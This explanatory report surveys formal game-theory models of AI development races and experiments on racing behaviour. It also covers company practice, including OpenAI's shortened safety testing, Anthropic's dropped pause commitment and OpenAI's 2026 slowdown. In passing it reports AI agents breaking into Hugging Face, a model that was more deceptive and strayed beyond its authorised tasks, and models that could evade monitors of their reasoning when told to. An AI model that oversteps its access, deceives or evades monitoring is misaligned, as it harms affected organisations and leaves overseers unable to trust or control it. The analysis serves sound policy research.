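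Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and signed the July letter, so it has a stake in the debate. Even so, it wrote that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to keep a tested model ready on their own hardware.

Commey suggests two ways to get the same benefit without publishing weights. Providers could give identified investigators emergency access with fewer restrictions, or important organisations could hold a vetted model privately. Either arrangement would have to be in place before an attack. Anyone can download public weights without approval, which helped Hugging Face in July but makes access just as easy for attackers. Public weights also help only defenders who can run the model, and many smaller organisations lack the hardware and staff.

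## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

A formal model of an AI race treats each developer as a player in a game. The modeller sets out what the players can choose and what they could gain or lose, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In nearly all the models below, competing developers take less care or move faster than they would if they could agree on a common pace. The models differ on whether more rivals, closer rivals or more openness make this worse.

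### Trading safety for speed

Most later work builds on or reacts to a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

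The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own when e = 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result for teams that know one another's capabilities. If Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up, the leader chooses

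safety = Δ / e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, the follower's is 0.7 and enmity is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster.

The leader can't choose a safety level above 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. At 0.6, the leader's score would be 0.4, and the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3. The follower would then expect almost 0.3 from winning, compared with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 from losing, so it would cut its safety and win. At 0.5, the follower would have to go just below 0.2 to win, and would then expect slightly less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it can expect from losing.

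If the gap were only 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.17 and the chance of disaster would rise to 83%. With a gap of 0.6 or more, the chance of disaster would be zero.

Lower enmity also increases safety. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which all developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the teams in the example pledge half of the prize and consider the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, winning matters less, effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This works only if the teams expect the winner to keep its promise.

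### More competitors

Adding teams raises the risk because it tends to bring the top two closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ / (n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is therefore

risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

For larger values of μ, the formula needs a correction because safety can't exceed 1. The table uses the full formula from Bova and colleagues, with μ = 1.

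| Number of teams | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |

These percentages depend heavily on μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ were 4, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would face a risk of only 12%, because one of them would usually be far ahead.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

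They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, ten firms compete for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 50, whether or not it stays in the race. A firm that races expects 0.7 × 100 / 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. If it drops out and the risk falls to 29%, it expects −0.29 × 50 = −14.5. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, but none gains by leaving alone. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, though a wish to look responsible would also explain it.

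In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting every firm's compute could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms.

### Closer competitors

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is always the most dangerous kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the trailing one is.

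In one model, two states each want to be the first to use a new military technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the one behind can catch up. In each period a state can wait, use a powerful version that it doesn't fully understand, or use a weaker version that it understands better. If the technology causes a disaster, it harms both states.

If hostility is moderate or the trailing state is far less capable, that state waits rather than gambling on a dangerous system, and the risk rises only if it catches up. This agrees with the earlier model. But a very hostile state that is only somewhat behind may decide that its best chance is to use a dangerous system now. If it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is behind but could still win by taking a short cut.

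*Racing to the Precipice* can't produce this result because its teams compete once, with fixed capabilities, and a follower that knows it is behind loses. The later model suggests that, for companies, the follower to worry about is one with a strong AI model and a lot to lose from staying second.

### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that the risk can rise as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether reducing safety would make it win. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, both know that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race.

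Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how reliably the better performer wins. In the original model, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. They allow for luck by introducing a "decisiveness" parameter, m. With two players, the one whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

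Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88% chance at m = 20.

Learning a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. Players compete harder if they discover that they are close, and relax if they discover that they are far apart. The first effect is stronger in very decisive races, but the second is stronger in less decisive ones, where openness about capabilities makes the race safer than if each player knew only its own. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), puts the turning point between the two cases at about m = 6 for one set of values. In both versions of the game, the race is safest when players don't know even their own capability, but this has little practical use because developers test their models constantly.

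The 2022 draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have taken fewer precautions, and because each player has less reason to be careful when its own care provides only part of the protection.

A lead seems less decisive in the chatbot market than in the original model of the race, since many customers use several services and the leading models are close substitutes. If that is also true of future systems, publishing what models can do is more likely to reduce the risk than increase it. But an AI that quickly improved itself could make a small lead decisive, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

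### When safety measures do harm

Safer technology can lead competitors to take bigger risks, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. It occurs when competitors have so far avoided the most dangerous version of a technology.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 40% chance. Both states use the weaker one. Safety researchers then halve the danger of the powerful version to 20%, which is enough to persuade a state to use it. The risk of disaster has risen from 2% to 20%, although neither version has become more dangerous. Everyone is safer than at the start only if researchers get the powerful version's risk below 2%. If the states are hostile enough to be using the powerful version already, any safety improvement to it reduces the risk immediately.

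Regulation can also backfire in the evolutionary models that Han and colleagues published between 2019 and 2021. Firms in these models copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating the best response to a rival, so profitable habits spread through the industry. Bova and colleagues report that without policy incentives, these firms often ignore safety norms to try to beat their competitors. But in some conditions, haste benefits society as well as the firm, so a rule that enforces caution does harm.

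A much simpler two-firm version, with invented payoffs, shows why. A careful firm earns 10 from its products, while a hasty one earns 20 but has a chance p of a setback that leaves it with nothing. The firm that finishes first also wins a prize of 40, which the two split if they are equally fast. Two careful firms get 30 each, and two hasty ones expect 40 × (1 − p) each. A hasty firm facing a careful one expects 60 × (1 − p).

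| Chance of a setback | What a firm does if its rival is careful | What is best for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Hurries | Both hurry |
| 25% to 50% | Hurries | Both are careful |
| Above 50% | Stays careful | Both are careful |

A rule that requires care is most useful in the middle row and makes both firms worse off in the top row. In the bottom row, two careful firms don't need the rule, although a firm may still hurry if its rival does. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how dangerous haste is, which nobody may know in the early years of a technology. The example also counts only the firms' own losses. If a setback harms the public, haste stops being worthwhile at a lower value of p.

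### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does.

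The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs. If the risk is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. For example, if α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year, and g is one half, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

- If the risk is below 5% a year, two firms that are level at the threshold will not stay there. By racing together they gain 5% more growth a year than by keeping to the threshold, which is worth more to them than the safety.
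- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival carries on gives up growth of 10% a year, so it will not do so unless it expects the rival to slow down as well.
- Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not. A firm with a lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

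In the middle range, firms' expectations of each other matter as much as the danger itself. Both firms are acting rationally, even though both would like the race to end.

Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because it lowers both cutoffs. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers them to 2% and 4% a year. This is the opposite of risk compensation. It happens because firms in this model can keep to the safety threshold and still grow almost as fast as they would by racing.

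The model also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on close competitors. In that paper a tie leads to certain disaster, but here cooperation settles at a tie because the firms can watch each other and respond. When one firm is ahead and pacing is worthwhile, the leader slows down or stops and lets the other catch up, though it sometimes races further past the safety threshold first. Both then advance at the pace of safety progress.

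### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh represent built but unreleased models by assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden and earns nothing until the firm deploys the model after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit.

The limits below come from their formula with the values used above, for firms that discount future profits by 12% a year.

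| Risk beyond the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.2% a year | 7 months |
| 5.5% a year | 17 months |
| 7% a year | 6.5 years |

OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. A delay of that length would matter only if the risk were barely high enough to make pacing attractive. With other values, the limits could be much tighter. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the table shows how sensitive an agreement is to secrecy, not how long real companies could cooperate. As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal progress.

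A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a less simple view of transparency. It models a race in which a firm that stops developing can't start again, and the danger comes from building more advanced technology rather than using it. A firm wants to continue as long as the next step raises its profit by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. If a step adds 8% to profit and carries a 3% risk of ending the industry, the firm takes it whatever its rival does. If the risk is 10%, the firm would rather stop if its rival does too.

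When firms can see each other perfectly, they all stop by the point where this balance turns. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nobody left to race against. But if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

Firms may also suspect that a rival is reckless and will never stop. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops first. Speeding up detection further solves the problem.

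These results are consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close they are and can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can reward it by slowing down too. A monthly report on each company's progress could lead companies to cut corners or to slow down, depending on whether they had an arrangement that the report could help enforce.

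### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the incentive to race into parts and estimates the size of each. In its model, several AI laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on improving capabilities. A slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each stage. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of the laboratories with nothing.

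Surviving laboratories keep the ordinary value of their business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. In the main example, a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepted it. For N identical laboratories, the answer is

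Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

- 0.25% is ordinary impatience (r). Laboratories that set one pace for all of them would count only this.
- 0.50% arises because each laboratory considers only its own loss from the danger it creates, and ignores the losses of the other two.
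- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize. What one laboratory gains in odds the others lose, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

| | Share of compute spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
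| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, with one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend 50% of their compute on capabilities. The model therefore shows what could explain laboratories racing this fast, but not whether they would. In the model, impatience and ignored harm are too small to explain such a race on their own.

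The share of the danger due to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 75%, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%, while removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance is 25%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%. Averaged over the two orders, the contest is the larger cause in the high-risk scenario but not in the low-risk one.

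The extreme restraint in the bottom row is hard to take literally because the model's assumptions favor waiting. The model assumes that laboratories earn nothing from customers along the way, face no foreign competitors and run no further danger once the takeoff is over. When Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, the best common pace still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

In Gan's model, extra safety work helps less in a race because laboratories respond by doing more capability research. When the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety rises from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%.

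Restraint by one laboratory also achieves little. If it alone adopts the slow common pace, the other two reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to caution, because its competitors should slow down in response. Rivals slow down in both models in this case, so the models differ mostly in how much. Gan also finds that with a smaller prize, rivals can respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

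Adding laboratories doesn't always make them race harder. In the table, an extra laboratory adds no danger if all of them keep the same pace. Gan also considers the case where each laboratory brings its own fixed amount of danger. In that case, adding laboratories beyond the third can make them race less hard, although the total risk still rises with each addition up to five, the largest number tested.

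### Sharing every finding

In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, which removes the contest. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others equally, so a laboratory that speeds up faces all the danger it adds. The reduction in hazard needed to justify another month of delay drops from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common pace.

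Sharing has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where giving a follower the leader's capability closes the gap and makes the leader abandon safety altogether. The results are compatible because the older model's teams become level only once and can still win by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's model any later advance is also shared, so teams gain nothing by hurrying.

Gan names three ways in which real openness falls short of this ideal. Delayed publication gives the publisher a temporary lead, private research gives a lasting one, and foreign competitors can also read the findings. Open-weight releases fall further short because they spread a finished model, rarely a leader's best, rather than the discoveries behind it. Such a release looks more like the one-off levelling in *Racing to the Precipice*, since it brings followers closer without ending the contest for the next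 model. Gan's result therefore gives little support to the idea that today's open-weight models make the race less intense.

### What the models take as given

Most of these models start with a fixed number of developers and fixed rules for how fast each can advance. Nobody in them publishes weights, distils a rival's model, hires its staff or enters the market because a competitor's success has attracted investors. Stafford and colleagues let a follower catch up, but its progress doesn't depend on how fast the leader goes or what the leader reveals. Gan compares full sharing with none, but the laboratories don't choose between them. The models can therefore help to predict what diffusion does to risk, but not whether racing causes diffusion. (Xu and colleagues' model of openness has the opposite limitation, since its developers choose what to disclose but no disaster can happen.)

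Fast copying could either weaken or strengthen the pressure to race. If followers can copy a new model within a few months, a lead is worth less, and in Gan's model, halving the value of a head start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But a developer whose lead will soon disappear might also hurry to earn what it can in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn more while they are ahead, but their rivals can't catch up by copying them, so the model can't show which effect is stronger.

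These models also leave out misuse. In them, a disaster comes from the developers' own haste, usually the leader's, and harms all the players, who don't include a criminal who downloads an AI model. If three laboratories shared everything they learned with the public, Gan's calculation would include the benefit of their slowing down but not the attacks that others could carry out with the published findings.

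## Do people and companies take less care when they race?

Most formal models predict that racing makes developers less careful. Researchers have tested this by simulating the race on a small scale with paid volunteers and with language models. AI companies' testing times, written promises and postponed releases provide further evidence.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player took the role of a company and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The race worked as follows:

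1. Two players each choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. After every round they see each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.
2. A Safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
3. Each round also pays a few points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
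4. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that the race ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
5. The player who is further ahead wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who are level get 50 each.
6. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser runs no such risk.

The chance of a setback is

p × (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds)

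where p is the maximum risk. The researchers set p at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in points, if the race lasts exactly nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
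| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, and even in the riskiest group that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Choosing Unsafe therefore doesn't by itself show that a player is reckless, and a careful player has good reason to worry about a rival who takes one small risk.

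### What the volunteers did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support either of the predictions the researchers had made before collecting it: that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, and that people's choices in a separate gambling task would be linked to how often they chose Unsafe.

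The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Han's evolutionary theory had predicted a much stronger response to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the theory's main version, players choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han got the theory closer to the data only by assuming that players behave much more randomly.

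After the planned tests came back negative, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In a simple analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The evidence for copying was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

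The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker still, although that claim is in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe fell by about 26% for each step they were ahead. That result is borderline (p = 0.048), and it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead made them slightly more likely, if anything, to choose it again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

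Fernández Domingos and Han varied the size of the setback, but every volunteer had a rival, so their experiment can't show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Having some players try to reach a target by themselves, with the same steps and risk, would test that directly.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the first experiment, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of its choices, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

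GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, whereas nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and Claude Sonnet 5 responded most to the rival's previous move.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. In these races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% of the time in the lead, as one would expect if players take less care when they fear falling behind. But when its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

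It is also doubtful whether such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. In another test, they relabelled the two choices P and Q without otherwise changing the game, and the model played differently depending on which letter stood for Safe.

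The language-model results are therefore evidence about particular models and prompts, and almost none about companies. The human experiment is somewhat more relevant, because people run companies and the volunteers tended to match a rival's risks. But each volunteer risked only a few pounds of their own money. An AI developer can harm people who never joined the race, which might make it less careful than a volunteer, though its lawyers, regulators and worried employees might make it more careful. Volunteers also saw exactly how careful their rival had been after every round, whereas developers see each other's release dates and published policies but usually not each other's tests.

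### OpenAI's testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. Eight people familiar with the matter also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, while some now had less than a week. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

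Both accounts link the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. But OpenAI gave another explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report. It said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A company that updates a model every few weeks can't spend six months testing each version, and may not need to if little has changed.

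Automation could explain why tests take less time, but not why OpenAI updates its models so often. Competition is one likely reason for that. Testers also complained that the work had become less thorough, and automation doesn't show that they were wrong. They may have their own reasons to want more time, but they were among the few people who could judge how thorough the testing was.

OpenAI also had a reason to think that short tests were enough. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm through biology or cyberattacks, with or without safeguards. If that was true, hurrying added little risk. But OpenAI knew this only from its own tests, so the argument depends on the testing that critics had questioned.

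### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated "High" would make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

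The April 2025 version includes a section on rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, and it may relax them only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- it says publicly that it is making the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

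Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report criticism of this rule, including from the physicist Max Tegmark. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it does so only in part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 20%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be far more protective than the rival. The first condition might not prevent this, because attackers who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one. How far OpenAI could lower its safeguards would then depend on the least careful developer with a powerful model.

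Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its safety advisers judge whether safeguards are good enough, they consider four things, including the danger that other companies' models already pose. The conditions above, including the public announcement, apply only to a formal change in the level of safeguards.

All of this allows companies to take less care, but it doesn't show that they have done so. When OpenAI announced major changes to its safeguards in August and November 2026, it made them stricter.

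### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

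Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials ended after stronger models had already come out.
- Governments had not acted as it had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
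- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of protection against theft of weights "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

The policy itself puts more weight on competition. In it, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others with weak safeguards carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, considers this argument the company's main justification (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

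The other reasons also depend partly on competition. A security standard that nobody can meet is a reason to wait. It becomes a reason to drop a promise to wait only if waiting would hurt the company. Waiting hurts a company that has rivals, but even without rivals it would hurt one with large debts to its investors or great ambitions.

Anthropic also argues that a pause would hurt the company and could make the world less safe. Gan's race model gives only limited support to the second claim, since one laboratory's restraint in the model still made a catastrophe less likely. For a pause to make things worse, a careful developer at the frontier would have to do some good that it could not do from behind, such as setting standards that others follow.

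Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has set standards for other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's 2023 policy within a few months, which is the kind of "race to the top" Anthropic had hoped for. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies. But the other companies copied a published document, and it is unclear whether they would still have done so if Anthropic's models had been a year behind.

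thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. Anthropic did add new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it must have outside experts review the report in some circumstances. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes these goals as non-binding.

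Anthropic's policy change is good evidence that competition weakens promises. It is weaker evidence about day-to-day care, because Anthropic dropped the commitment before reaching the levels at which it expected to struggle to keep it. There is no known pause that the old policy would have caused in February 2026.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI did pause that summer, after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it also concluded that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes what it did next:

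- It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.
- It put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.
- It kept many other research jobs paused until they met new security requirements.
- It extended automatic monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 83% of the computing power for the work itself, a direct trade of speed for safety like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the paused work would have to wait for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Axios' *OpenAI's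 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) points out that the slowdown may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly held up a model because of its cyber abilities.

The delay to Astra itself was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August finding. It went first to a limited group, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. In its safety overview, it reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. It also reported that, when testers told them to try, models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning.

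GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of restraint. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but shelved it in September after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back, and says that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

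Not releasing GPT-6.1 put OpenAI at a limited disadvantage, since it was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, a company that always put speed first would have released GPT-6.1.

### Whether the market rewards care

A developer may have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers avoid unreliable products, people who suffer harm can sue, and a bad accident can ruin a company's reputation. For example, the fault that made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe also made it a worse product, because businesses don't want an AI agent working on their computers to deceive them or exceed its instructions.

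Developers can also compete on safety and price at once. UDN's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客* reports that on one day in September 2026, OpenAI invited outside evaluators to examine its models from the training stage onwards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic launched models that cost less than their predecessors, by half for OpenAI and about 40% for Anthropic.

A common objection to relying on markets and courts to keep developers careful is that they punish only failures that people can see and trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a test lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $300 million, but creates a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion if the public learned who was to blame. If people would trace every such accident to the developer, the expected loss is $400 million, so the developer runs the test. If they would trace only half,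 the expected loss falls to $200 million, and skipping the test is profitable. Harm to outsiders doesn't enter the calculation unless they can make the developer pay for it.

OpenAI's record supports this reply. Outsiders learned about the shorter tests of 2025 only because insiders talked to a newspaper. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept its promises. OpenAI acknowledged that before July 2026 it did not monitor all of the training and other work in which its models used tools. It closed that gap after the break-in at Hugging Face, which was public. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's August announcement also came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

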